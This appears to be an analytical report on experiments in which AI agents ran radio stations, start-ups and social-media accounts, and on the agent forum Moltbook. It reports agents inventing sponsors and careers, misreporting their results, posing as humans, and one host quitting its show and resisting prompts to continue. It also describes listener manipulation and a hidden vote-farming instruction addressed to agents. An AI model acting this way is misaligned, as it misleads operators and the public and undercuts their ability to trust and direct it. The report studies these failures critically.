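Another listener noticed that the station had played Darude's "Sandstorm" 228 times in two weeks, or about 16 times a day. The repetition may reflect a small music collection rather than an obsession with the song. A day has room for 360 four-minute songs, so a station that rotated evenly through 22 songs would play each one about 16 times.

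### GPT's uneventful station

GPT's breaks were slow and read more like short stories than radio. They often mentioned a song's producer and year of release. GPT referred to real political figures and organisations 1.3 times a day on average and never more than 11 times in a day, while each of the other stations made more than 100 such references on several days.

GPT's station also had a much more varied vocabulary. Andon measured its type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, at 35%, well above the other three stations. The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words recur, so the comparison is fair only if Andon used samples of similar length. Andon said the station is what AI radio sounds like "when nothing goes wrong", according to The Decoder.

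### Claude's activism and resignation

In January 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across news of a fatal shooting in Minneapolis by agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. It named the victim on air and condemned the White House. On January 8 it played Lucy Dacus's "Night Shift" four times in honour of "the sacred work of showing up". By the next day it had spent the rest of its $37.50 budget on songs that fitted the cause, including Bob Marley's "Get Up, Stand Up" and Pete Seeger's "Solidarity Forever". It also presented ordinary pop songs, such as Katy Perry's "Roar", as protest anthems.

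The tone became more urgent over the following six weeks. Andon counted 20 uses of emphatic capitals, such as "RIGHT NOW" and "CONFIRMED", in the days after the shooting and 1,390 by mid-February. On January 22, the day before a large strike in Minneapolis, Claude appealed on air to federal agents: "You still have TIME to refuse orders."

*AI radio hosts demonstrate why AI can’t be trusted alone*, O'Brien's report for The Verge, says in a subheading that Claude "tried to incite a revolution". That overstates what Claude did, which was to broadcast an appeal to question orders to almost nobody. But the appeal was plainly political agitation, and few companies would want to sponsor it.

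Claude also took an interest in labour unions and work-life balance, and began to question its own working conditions. At 8:55 a.m. on March 4, it announced it was ending the show. It said it had been broadcasting for sixteen hours "into essentially complete silence" and that nobody needed the programme. It told any listeners to support Freedom for Immigrants, local bail funds and similar groups instead. The station had been running since the winter, so the sixteen hours probably covered only the history the model could still see.

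Andon had trouble keeping the station on the air because Claude objected that working around the clock was inhumane. Andon set up an automatic message that encouraged the agent to continue whenever it tried to stop. Claude treated the message as coming from an authority figure and became rebellious. In the March 4 broadcast, it complained that the system kept telling it to "keep things fresh and engaging" and cited the messages as proof that "this design is built to keep me performing".

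The complaint was partly accurate. Claude's prompt included an instruction to expect to broadcast forever, hardly anyone was listening, and a program prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. None of this shows that the model suffered. It had learned from a lot of human writing about pointless work, so it may have produced the kind of speech a person might write after sixteen hours alone in a studio.

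### A $45 sponsor and several imaginary ones

Gemini made the only real sponsorship deal, selling a startup a month of advertising for $45. Several other deals fell through. Barrett Media (2026), a radio industry publication, puts the four stations' combined revenue over about six months at a few hundred dollars. Most of that must have come from something other than sponsorship, perhaps from listeners, since one Hacker News user heard Grok's station thank somebody for a donation.

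Grok claimed to be doing excellent business with "xAI sponsors" (xAI is the company that developed Grok) and "crypto sponsors", but none of these sponsors existed. Grok probably invented sponsors rather than, say, awards because its goal was to make a profit. Radio stations also commonly mention sponsors, just as pitch emails like the ones the Village's agents wrote commonly include endorsements.

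The invented sponsors are harder to call deception. A false report of income might please an operator who wants profit, or persuade a real company to advertise, but there is no sign that anyone believed Grok or that it gained anything. In the Village's merchandise contest, two agents made the opposite mistake, thinking they had sold nothing when they had orders. Agents seem prone to both overstating and understating their own income, which is a reason to check the bank balance before inferring a motive.

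Andon's vending machine at Anthropic's office did much better as a business. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after six months "it was doing so well that it started to become a bit boring". Petersson has an interest in saying so, but the difference is plausible. People in an office already want snacks and walk past the machine every day, and each sale is immediate evidence of what they will buy. A radio station needs listeners before it has anything to offer advertisers, and for months these stations had almost none.

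### After the public launch

Andon opened the stations to the public in mid-May 2026, and thousands of people tuned in. It published a follow-up on July 7. Shimabukuro (2026) summarises the follow-up in an article written with help from ChatGPT, so the details are second-hand. The numbers are at least consistent, since the four revenue figures add up to the stated total of about $5,700 and Claude's listening hours match its stated 41% share.

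| Station | Hours of listening since launch | Revenue since launch | Revenue per hour of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Frequencies (Claude) | 11,200 | $2,662 | $0.24 |
| Backlink Broadcast (Gemini) | 9,700 | $1,948 | $0.20 |
| OpenAIR (GPT) | 4,300 | $586 | $0.14 |
| Grok and Roll Radio (Grok) | 2,400 | $505 | $0.21 |

The audience was still small. If the figures cover all 54 days from the launch to July 7, Claude's station averaged about nine listeners at a time. The agents tended to spend their income quickly on more songs, so it was not profit. They had the tools to write software, buy advertisements and email people, but they mostly bought music, talked and reacted to listeners.

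Andon observed that Claude often acknowledged individual listeners and developed a warmer style, while GPT engaged with them less. That may well explain part of Claude's lead. But the best press stories in May had also been about Claude and Gemini, which together got three quarters of the listening. People who came to hear the host that had tried to quit would have chosen Claude's station, Thinking Frequencies, even though Opus 4.7 had by then replaced the model that tried to quit. As with HustleGPT and ChaosGPT, much of the audience came from coverage of the experiment, so the ranking is poor evidence of which agent is best at attracting listeners.

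Time spent listening is a doubtful measure of quality. When Grok was stuck on "All Blues", about ten people were listening, and one of them was amused that the average session still exceeded five minutes. Another joked that people were staying to find out whether the station was really broken. An agent that learned only from session length could treat getting stuck as a success.

Some of the new listeners tried to manipulate the hosts. One paid Grok a dollar, and Grok treated them as a major sponsor, mentioning them 131 times. The sponsor was real and the dollar was income, so Grok was following its instruction in a loose sense, but selling mentions at that price will make it hard to charge the next advertiser $45.

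Other listeners persuaded Gemini to change languages and, once, to broadcast a Nazi marching song, for which it later apologised. Shimabukuro compares this to prompt injection. When people tried prompt injection on Truth Terminal, Ayrey controlled the bot's access to its money, but on Andon FM the agent that read listeners' messages also controlled the broadcast.

### Why the stations drifted

The profit goal explains why the agents looked for sponsors and probably why Grok made some up, but it does not explain most of what went wrong. Claude spent its money on a political cause and then told its audience to do something more useful. Flash used jargon that would have driven away any listeners it had. An agent that cared only about profit would have had little reason to do either.

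A better explanation for the repetition is that the models copied their own earlier speech. Truth Terminal's posts followed its feed, and a host that runs all day has a lot of its own speech to follow. If the last twenty breaks ended with "Stay in the manifest", the next one will most likely end the same way. A phrase will spread whenever each use leads, on average, to more than one further use.

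Flash's numbers fit this account. If it used the phrase once on January 6, its use roughly tripled every day to reach 80 on January 10, then grew by about 30% a day to reach 229 on January 14. Growth should slow like this as the model runs out of breaks that don't already contain the phrase. In the earlier illustration, false posts multiplied because of how followers responded, but Flash's phrase could spread without anyone liking or even hearing it.

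Claude's capitals may have multiplied in the same way. Its song purchases probably reinforced the theme, since a host with a library of protest songs has to keep introducing them. Lack of money made things worse on every station, because an agent that can afford only a few dozen songs must find something new to say about each one hundreds of times.

Andon attributes the poor business results partly to its overly simple harness. An agent that is mostly prompted for the next song and the next few sentences has little opportunity to plan a sales campaign. A better harness might also have kept Grok's notes off the air, for example by broadcasting only text that the model had marked as speech. One Hacker News commenter guessed that Grok's long history had pushed the original prompt out of its context window. Petersson blamed the model, saying that Grok 4.3 was "not doing so well".

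The lack of an audience mattered most for Claude, which gave it as a reason for quitting. It also meant that nobody complained. A human host who called people biological processors would quickly get complaints. There is a little evidence that outside comments can help. The donor on Grok's station asked for more variety, and Grok responded with a piece by Bill Evans, who had played piano on "All Blues".

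GPT had the same prompt and much the same conditions, including a silent audience, yet it remained stable. A thin harness and a silent audience therefore aren't enough to destabilize a station, and the choice of model must matter a good deal. Haiku and Flash are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, which may be why they drifted so far. Claude's station became more stable under Opus 4.7, but Andon changed the models, the harness and the size of the audience at around the same time, so it's unclear how much each change contributed.

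According to The Decoder, Andon thinks Claude's fixation on this particular shooting was "probably arbitrary" and that different news would have radicalised it over a different cause. The choice of shooting probably was arbitrary, since Claude took its subject from whatever its web search returned that week. But Andon also assumes that Claude would have become an activist about something. In a quiet news week, it might have kept talking about music or entered its spiritual phase earlier (two copies of Claude had drifted towards religion in the Infinite Backrooms without any news to prompt them). Andon ran only one Claude station, and a commenter on Hacker News suggested running two to see whether they develop similar personalities.

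### How Andon intervened

Petersson describes Andon's companies as having no "humans in the loop", and no person approved what the stations broadcast. Andon could still change or stop everything. It wrote the encouragement message, replaced the models and moved the stations to the harness that runs its store and café.

Requiring approval for every break would have been impractical, since a station can produce hundreds a day. Requiring it only for song purchases would have meant far fewer decisions, because the agents could rarely afford a song. This could have stopped Claude from emptying its account in January, and might have caught the Nazi march if Gemini had to buy it. It would not have addressed the problems with the manifest or the weather. Someone at Andon could have noticed those by listening for ten minutes, but the company let them continue for months because it wanted to see what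 the models would do. Andon later paused Grok's station because it had deteriorated so badly.

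## Kyle Law on LinkedIn and other agents run by individuals

Sage and Andon Labs employ people to look after their agents, but anyone with a spare computer or a subscription to an agent platform can give an agent an account and a goal. The journalist Evan Ratliff did so for a season of his podcast, *Shell Game*. Most of the other people in this section were selling an app or a growth tool.

In the summer of 2025 Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up in which every other founder and employee was an agent. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists five of them: Kyle Law, who shared the job of chief executive with Ratliff; the heads of sales, technology and human resources; and a junior sales associate. The agents ran on Lindy AI, a platform that gave each one an email address, a phone number and a Slack account. Their main task was to create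 an app, and they built Sloth Surf, which sends an agent to waste time online on the user's behalf and emails back a summary.

### Kyle's career, real and invented

Kyle's first prompt was a few lines long. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff recalls telling it roughly that it was "a startup guy" thinking about co-founding a company. He then phoned Kyle and asked it to say more about itself. Kyle replied that it had gone to Stanford and had worked at two start-ups, none of which was in the prompt. The harness saved the conversation to a Google document called Kyle's memory, which Kyle consulted in every later conversation. Each retelling added another entry. The document grew to about 300 pages.

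The charity endorsement in the Village's emails took hold in much the same way. But Kyle had no audience when it invented the degree, so trying to gain followers can't explain the invention. Ratliff had asked a model playing a founder for a background, and the model supplied a typical one.

That August, Ratliff prompted Kyle to create and fill out its own LinkedIn profile. According to the passage from his Wired article in beSpacific's *My AI Agent ‘Cofounder’ Conquered LinkedIn. Then It Got Banned*, LinkedIn's security check was a code sent to Kyle's email address, and Kyle could read its own email. The profile combined Kyle's real work at HurumoAI with an invented past. Ratliff doesn't mention a follower target.

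Each of Kyle's posts began with a short, punchy claim, continued for about two paragraphs and ended with a question to readers, such as what their hardest hiring experience had been. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff quotes one opening, "Hiring is easy. Keeping people when you pivot—now that's hard", and another, "Hiring is hard. Hiring fast is better." The two contradict each other, but a reader who sees one post a week is unlikely to notice, and the closing question invites comments regardless of the opening claim.

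Over about five months, the profile gained more than 300 connections and several hundred other followers. Ratliff thinks most of the connections knew that Kyle was an AI, "but not all", though he gives no basis for that estimate. Kyle itself was inconsistent about being an AI. In emails to investors, it described HurumoAI as the first start-up that an AI had co-founded and led. At other times it occasionally denied being an AI, even though its memory document recorded that it was one.

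People in LinkedIn's marketing department had heard *Shell Game* and invited Ratliff and Kyle to talk about AI agents. The two spoke by video to more than 500 LinkedIn employees, and LinkedIn banned Kyle the next day. The timing suggests that the talk alerted someone who enforces the rules to the profile, though nobody at LinkedIn has publicly explained why the ban followed the talk.

LinkedIn objected to "inauthentic engagement". Ratliff replied that LinkedIn offers to rewrite its members' posts with AI and that, by one estimate, AI already generates more than half of the posts there. His complaint is fair about Kyle's posts but less convincing about Kyle's profile, because people use LinkedIn to check each other's careers, and Kyle, unlike a member who rewrites posts with AI, has no real career to check.

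LinkedIn had banned HurumoAI's other agents soon after they joined. Ratliff doesn't know why Kyle lasted, and it may have been luck. If each of five profiles had a one-in-five chance of escaping notice for five months, the chance that at least one would last that long is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about two in three. Megan or Tyler might have done as well as Kyle on LinkedIn if they had had as much time.

The audience was also modest, at several hundred connections, which is normal for someone who has worked in an office for a few years. The invitation that made Kyle famous came from people who already knew the podcast, much as ChaosGPT's followers came from the press coverage.

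### Starting and stopping

Ratliff hoped at first that the agents would build the company by themselves within a week, but they sat idle because agents of this kind act only when something triggers them. He then set up calendar alerts and let incoming emails and Slack messages trigger them too. Accounts that seem to post on their own initiative are usually triggered by a timer.

Stopping them was harder, because each agent's message triggered the others. One would mention a weekend hike (they all claimed to hike around San Francisco), another would praise the trail, and the exchange would continue until the platform's credits ran out. According to Rock-Torcivia, Ratliff once joked about a company offsite, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using $30 of credits before he shut them down.

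In a chat of five agents, each message reaches the other four agents. If each of them replies to a quarter of the messages it receives, every message produces one reply on average and the chat can sustain itself. At any higher rate, the chat grows. Ratliff found he could contain the chats by telling each agent to send only one or two messages, which limits five agents to ten messages. An account that grows by replying to strangers needs a similar limit, since some of the strangers are also agents.

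Ratliff also found that the agents were too ready to help outsiders. They acted on product suggestions without evaluating them, and they gave away company information unless he told them not to. A stranger could pretend to have gone on a trip with Kyle, and Kyle would agree, invent more details and store the friendship in memory. Ratliff had no reliable way to prevent this.

He estimates that about 10% of what the agents told him was made up. One reported that user testing had produced 200 users when no testing had taken place. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's account of its own success. A follower count is more reliable because it comes from the platform.

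Ratliff also warns that small changes to a prompt can completely change an agent's behavior, so outsiders who haven't seen the full prompt can't tell how much of an experiment is "a stage play". This applies to HurumoAI too, since he told his agents to play start-up employees and Kyle's hustling posts fit that role.

### Larry's TikTok slideshows

Oliver Henry, who works for the payments company RevenueCat, had an app called Snugly that redesigns photographs of rooms, and he disliked marketing it. In early 2026 he installed OpenClaw, an open-source harness, on an old gaming PC and named the resulting agent Larry. (OpenClaw agents also became the main users of Moltbook, a social network of their own.)

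The well-known version of Larry's instruction comes from a video in which the YouTuber Greg Isenberg said he had given OpenClaw "one job: go viral", as Luminary Lane's *Greg Isenberg Gave OpenClaw One Job* (2026) reports. Henry describes the instruction differently in Profitable Founder's *How I Make Money with OpenClaw (+Free Skill)*, where he explains that Larry tracks how many people view each slideshow, how many of them install the app and how many of those start paying. Larry should change the closing appeal if a slideshow gets many views but few installs, and the opening line if it gets few views but a large share of the viewers install the app.

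For each post, Larry writes a hook (the line of text on the first image), generates six pictures, adds the text and a caption, and uploads everything as a draft. *How an AI Agent Got Millions of TikTok Views in One Week*, by Postiz, the company whose scheduling tool Larry uses, puts the cost at $0.50 per slideshow, or half that in overnight batches. Larry also keeps a log of every post's views and a file of instructions to itself. gu-log (2026), a blog narrated by another OpenClaw agent, retells Henry's article about the project and reports that the instruction file has more than 500 lines and that Larry rewrote it about 20 times in the first week.

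Henry told the podcast that the system was "fully automated, him posting himself", but both other accounts contradict this. Larry leaves drafts because its tool can't add music, so Henry opens TikTok, picks a trending sound and publishes each post. He also chooses among the 10 to 15 hooks that he and Larry produce in a session, and edits some of them. gu-log credits Larry with 95% of the work. That is about right as a share of time, since Larry spends 15 to 30 minutes on a slideshow and Henry takes about a minute to publish it, but Henry still controls everything that appears.

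Within five days one slideshow had 234,000 views, another had 167,000, and four had passed 100,000. Snugly's monthly subscription revenue reached $588. According to gu-log, some of the posts Henry had made by hand reached a million views. Larry saved him a great deal of work, but there is no evidence that it found a larger audience than he could.

Luminary Lane's *Oliver Henry's Larry on OpenClaw* (2026) reports that Larry got 8 million TikTok views in one week and had $714 in monthly revenue. This later view count is harder to believe, because it would take about 34 slideshows as popular as the one that reached 234,000. Henry's article about Larry got about 7 million impressions on X, and someone may have confused the two figures.

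Most of the money came from other sources. gu-log reports that Larry made Henry more than $4,000 in a week, about seven times the app's monthly subscription revenue. Henry lists his sources of income as his apps, affiliate links in the article, and a crypto token that had appeared in Larry's name. As with HustleGPT, he probably earned more from the story of the agent than from the agent's work. His own X account, which had fewer than 2,000 followers before the article, grew roughly tenfold.

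### Invented landlords and deliberate mistakes

One of Larry's hooks read "My landlord wouldn't renovate my living room until I showed her this". Another was about a boyfriend who refused to pay for a new bedroom. The landlord, the boyfriend and the rooms were all made up. Larry asked the image model for an "iPhone photo" with realistic lighting, and put mugs and a remote control in the "before" pictures because viewers didn't connect with empty rooms.

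The hooks are made up, and they come closer to deception than most of the false statements by the Village's agents or the radio hosts. Larry recorded how many views each hook got and used the record to write more, so the false stories recurred because they drew views. This is the same feedback loop as in the earlier illustration of false posts, with a person choosing from the results. Still, nobody has asked viewers whether they believed the landlord was real, and many people would recognise the line as advertising. Henry was also at least as responsible as the agent for any deception, since he approved and published every post.

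Some errors were deliberate. Henry says they would label a 1970s-style room as 1990s, because older viewers loved to correct the date and TikTok then showed the post to more people. He discovered the value of mistakes by accident, when the oven and hob were missing from the later pictures in a slideshow about a kitchen. He thought it wouldn't work but published it anyway, and it became the most popular of all because viewers rushed to point out the mistake.

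The kitchen example shows that an approval gate stops only what the reviewer wants to stop, even when the reviewer is alert and careful. Henry saw the fault in the draft and let it through, and the audience rewarded him for it.

Henry doubted that the kitchen post brought many paying customers. The day after an earlier slideshow became the first to reach 200,000 views, Larry reported that nobody had subscribed. If one view in 67,000 led to a subscription, 200,000 views would produce three subscriptions on average, with only about a 5% chance of none, so the true rate was probably lower. An agent that saw only the view count would have made more slideshows like that one. Because Larry could also see subscriptions, it added a questionnaire to the app that asked new users which room they wanted to change, and Henry built a matching payment screen. Henry gives no subscription figures for before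 and after these changes.

### Growing an X account by replying

A new account on X has almost no readers. If it replies to a popular post, that post's readers may see the reply, and a few may follow the account. This suits agents well because a language model can read a post and write a relevant reply in seconds. aixbt and the first Spore.fun agent both wrote far more replies than posts.

Three people have described agents that work mainly this way. The agent in swapp19902's *How I built @moltybuilds90's autonomous loop* has the plainest audience goal of any agent run by an individual, which is to reach 10,000 "real followers" while its operator sleeps. Renze's *What I learned running autonomous Twitter engagement* (2026), written from the agent's point of view, describes a first night of automatic replies. Yadav's *Here's what an AI agent built on Claude actually did* presents X Autopilot,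 a tool he had just released as open source.

| Agent | Goal | Actions | Safeguards | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moltybuilds90 | 10,000 "real followers" on X | Replies, with the operator writing none of them | | Five replies between 06:52 and 11:28 UTC one night |
| Renze's agent | To join conversations about AI agents, with no follower target | Every three hours, checks mentions, searches and replies | A list of posts already answered, and a filter against crypto posts | Two replies |
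| X Autopilot | To grow the user's X audience and promote their product | Replies, likes, follows and private messages, adjusted to the size of the other account | None described | 900 more followers and three paying customers in six weeks |

The word "real" in the first goal rules out the quickest ways to reach 10,000 followers, which are buying fake ones or following thousands of accounts that follow back automatically. But X's counter doesn't separate real followers from fake ones, so an agent that learns from the counter would need some other check, such as whether new followers ever reply.

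Only Yadav reports a change in followers. He gained 900 in six weeks, or about 21 a day. At that rate, moltybuilds90's target would take 15 months. A person can gain followers nearly as fast. In *0 to 500 Twitter Followers in 30 Days*, deeflect describes starting from zero in June 2025 and reaching 500 in a month through replies and opinions, or about 17 a day. The comparison is rough because Yadav doesn't give his starting count, and an account that already has followers gains new ones more easily. X Autopilot also follows people, some of whom follow back, so the replies may explain only part of Yadav's growth.

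The agent clearly saved Yadav time. He had been spending more than two hours a day on X, which would have come to at least 84 hours over the six weeks. That may be reason enough to use an agent, even if it attracts no more followers than its owner would.

Five replies a night is a slow start for moltybuilds90. If that is typical, each reply would have to bring in five or six followers for the account to reach 10,000 within a year. The account's progress so far is unclear.

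Renze's post is the most open about failure. The agent found no mentions to answer, and most of its search results were irrelevant. It checked only every three hours, so it arrived late to the best conversations, which took place in real time. According to the post, both of the agent's replies "got engagement" and one of the threads had more than 38 million views, but a thread's view count is weak evidence of how many people read one reply in it. One of the replies opened by mentioning that its author had been running autonomously since February, so readers could tell it came from an agent.

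These projects have few limits beyond those their operators choose. The instructions in ClawHub's *Social Media Agent*, a ready-made OpenClaw skill, limit an agent to three to five tweets a day and require a 45-second wait between actions, mainly to avoid X's rate limits. That wait would still allow 1,920 likes, follows and other actions a day. X also has its own rules, and OpenTweet, which sells a posting tool, tells customers that X has not allowed automated replies to other people since February 2026.

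### Passing as a person

Yadav's favourite result was that "the replies don't read like a bot" and people answered as if to a real person. Others designed their agents to sound human. In *Autonomous AI agent for real time social engagement on X*, saidamurtazali wanted a tone "indistinguishable from a real user". Twin's *Monitor X accounts and auto-reply contextually* reports that an agent watched 17 accounts and posted ten replies, varying their style "to appear natural".

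Someone who answers an agent's thoughtful question about their work probably thinks a person read it and wanted to know. This false belief helps the account grow. The operators treat misleading people this way as success, while the people misled might well regard it as the main harm. The operators wrote down their intent, so the evidence of it is unusually clear, but it is evidence about them rather than the agent. The agent may never have written a false sentence, but the human name and photograph above its reply are misleading.

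This makes the usual checks less useful. A fact-checker could find every one of X Autopilot's replies accurate, and the three customers who discovered Yadav through an automated reply may be happy with what they bought. But they didn't know that no person had taken an interest in them, and a follower count doesn't show whether people know this.

### Who reports the results

Almost everyone who publishes numbers about these agents has something to sell. Yadav was promoting X Autopilot, and his announcement about growing an audience had 15 views and no comments. Henry disclosed that his article contained affiliate links to the scheduling tool, and the tool's maker then promoted the story. Larry, the agent, wrote part of that article, so some of the praise for Larry's judgment comes from Larry.

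Failures mostly go unreported. Henry told Profitable Founder that 1,600 people were using a free version of Larry, and cited one who had found a paying customer within two days. If luck alone gave one user in a hundred a good first week, 16 would have a success to post about, and the others would have little reason to post. A reader who saw only those 16 posts would conclude that the method works. To find out whether it does, someone would have to pick the accounts in advance, run some with the agent and some without, and publish all the results.

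Ratliff had the opposite incentive, because agents that fail are good material for a podcast. He had good reason to keep the embarrassing parts, and perhaps to choose the funniest, and he wasn't trying to sell Kyle. His account is therefore more useful than the others for learning how agents go wrong, but it probably doesn't represent how they usually behave.

In *AI Agents Took Over My App*, an account with no independent support, Igor writes that he asked an AI to help grow a website for engineers preparing for job interviews. He says that within two weeks it had created more than a thousand fake engineers with names, photographs and biographies, who posted designs, criticised each other's work and followed him. According to Igor, real people then signed up and joined in, and he could no longer tell which users were real.

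If true, this would be a clear example of specification gaming, since the AI would have met a request for growth by acting as the users itself. But Igor doesn't name the model, print the prompt or show any logs, and he words the request in several ways, from "help drive engagement" to "grow the platform". The AI would also have needed permission to create accounts in his database. He could have withdrawn that permission at any time, but he writes that he has "stopped fighting it". The post ends with the website's address.

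## Moltbook, where agents posted for each other's votes

Moltbook, a forum much like Reddit but for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Agents posted, commented and voted, while people were only supposed to watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the harness behind Larry's TikTok slideshows. Unlike Larry, which needed human viewers, an agent on Moltbook could become popular without any human readers.

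### The heartbeat and the rewards

According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an operator connected an agent to Moltbook by installing a file of instructions that added the site to the agent's "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent to work through a checklist. At each heartbeat the agent downloaded Moltbook's current checklist, looked at the feed and decided whether to comment or post. Heartbeats were about four hours apart at first and 30 minutes apart from February 5.

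Moltbook's instructions set no target for votes or followers, though they did encourage agents to "be the friend who shows up". Operators could add their own goals, which outsiders usually can't see.

Upvotes moved a post up the feed and added to its author's karma, a running reputation score. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes a homepage leaderboard based on karma. Agents could also gain followers. None of this was worth much outside the site unless the agent's operator held a crypto token whose price could rise with the attention.

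### Li's posting-interval test

Doubts about who wrote Moltbook's posts had a firmer basis than the single typo that made traders doubt Truth Terminal's. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that the security firm Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent.

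Li tried to separate the agents acting alone from those that people were prompting, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. An agent that posts on a timer should leave fairly even gaps between posts, but the gaps will be uneven if a person tells it to post whenever they have an idea.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.5. Li counted only posts, since agents comment in reaction to others, and included only agents with at least five posts.

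| Coefficient of variation | Li's reading | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

These are shares of 9,838 agents. The other 82% posted too rarely to classify, so the autonomous group is 2.7% of all agents in the data and the human-influenced group 9.6%. The shares depend heavily on the minimum number of posts and the period covered. In a version dated five days earlier, Li used ten days of data and required only three posts, and got 26.5% autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced.

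### What uneven gaps can mean

An agent can post unevenly on its own. Suppose its heartbeat wakes it at regular intervals, and each time it has the same probability *p* of finding something worth posting. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *p*), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three quarters of its heartbeats. An agent that posts at half of them scores 0.71 and counts as ambiguous.

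The heartbeat changed on February 5, during Li's fourteen days, which could push a fully automatic agent's score over the upper threshold. For example, twenty gaps of exactly four hours followed by a hundred of exactly half an hour give a score of 1.2.

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in early March and found 99 of them irregular. Most of these agents acted again within four minutes, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds, so the activity was clearly automated. These figures include comments, which Li left out, but they show that a script can be as irregular as a person.

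The method can also misclassify human-directed agents as autonomous, because timing doesn't show who chose the subject. For example, an agent looks autonomous even if its operator told it to "promote my token at every heartbeat". Simulated networks avoid this problem because researchers write all the prompts.

Li's main check used the shutdown that followed the breach. Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, by Li's account, and reset every agent's login, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that the agents people were actively prompting came back first.

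The shutdown could have caused much of that difference. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours scores about 1.5, and Li describes no correction for this. Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would tend to look human-influenced.

Li also reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes the rise to heartbeat agents, which needed no manual reconnection and returned first. That contradicts the other explanation. The shutdown dates are also doubtful. Li's start and end times are 68 hours apart, and the data include comments from February 2, when the site was supposedly down. Li produced the paper in under three weeks and warns that errors may remain.

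Content gave no support either, since promotional wording and similar signs of human involvement did not predict irregular timing in the final version. The open database is good evidence that people could and did interfere, but 54.8% is not a reliable estimate of the share of agents they were directing.

### Consciousness, Crustafarianism and the purge manifesto

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Li looked for the first post on each of six popular themes and checked how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

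| Theme | First author's timing | Fall in the theme's share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human", a phrase for the operator | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
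| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li takes the falls as a sign that people had been sustaining these themes. But "my human" came from Moltbook's own suggested topics and still fell further than consciousness or the religion did, so a fall after the shutdown can't show that a theme depended on people. The timing of the first poster is also weak evidence, because the method has problems and because whoever posted first did not necessarily inspire the thousands of posts that followed.

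The hostile posts are the ones that humans most plausibly directed. Their share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06%, and the best-known one, "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", came from an agent called "evil". Someone probably gave the agent that name and a matching persona. The manifesto had 65,306 upvotes by January 31, but January's vote counts are suspect, so that number doesn't show that agents agreed with it.

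The case is much weaker for consciousness. Li considers the first post, which linked error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, too sophisticated for an agent to have written unprompted, but language models write such posts easily. The theme also lasted, as Ayan (2026) found in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* that consciousness, identity and memory made up 7.4% of conversational posts over two months.

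Either a person or an agent could have come up with Crustafarianism, a religion on Moltbook. Its founding post included the line "63 Prophet seats remain", which Li regards as typical human absurdism. But the Claude copies in the Infinite Backrooms had invented a religion without a person choosing the subject.

Several of the most popular Moltbook screenshots that spread on other sites were the work of humans. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced them to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never appeared on Moltbook.

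### Farming votes and attention

Some accounts openly traded votes. Li found 118 identical posts headed "Karma for Karma", all from accounts that posted at very irregular intervals. *Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), which covers the site's first three days, lists a "crabkarmabot" that left 166 comments. Its name suggests someone built it to collect karma, but its instructions are not public.

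An account called thehackerman published 60 posts, 59 of them duplicates, containing a hidden request for "AI agents reading this" to upvote the post and follow an account called Hackerclaw, along with the commands for doing so. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler says that people had instructed this agent to behave that way, though the article doesn't explain how he knows. Riegler and Gautam don't report how many votes the posts gained from the hidden request.

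Most agents had little reason to vote for anyone. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Moltbook's general instructions recommended upvoting good posts, but the heartbeat checklist didn't include upvoting until about March 1. In the few days of data after that, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

Li found that agents' posts on topics Moltbook suggested averaged 38 upvotes, compared with fewer than eight for other posts. Timing may explain part of that gap, since "my human" posts were most common in January, when scores were unusually high.

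The highest post score Riegler and Gautam recorded in January was 315,446. In *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), Gautam, Olstad and colleagues followed the site until April 14 and found no post above 8,014. Nobody has explained the difference. Scripted voting seems likely, because in January anyone could register agents in bulk and the database was open.

Some karma may also date from that period. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 and only four posts. Even if each post had received 7,858 upvotes, the most in Zerhoudi's data, the four together would have brought in only about 31,000. A follower or karma count on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what an agent did to earn it.

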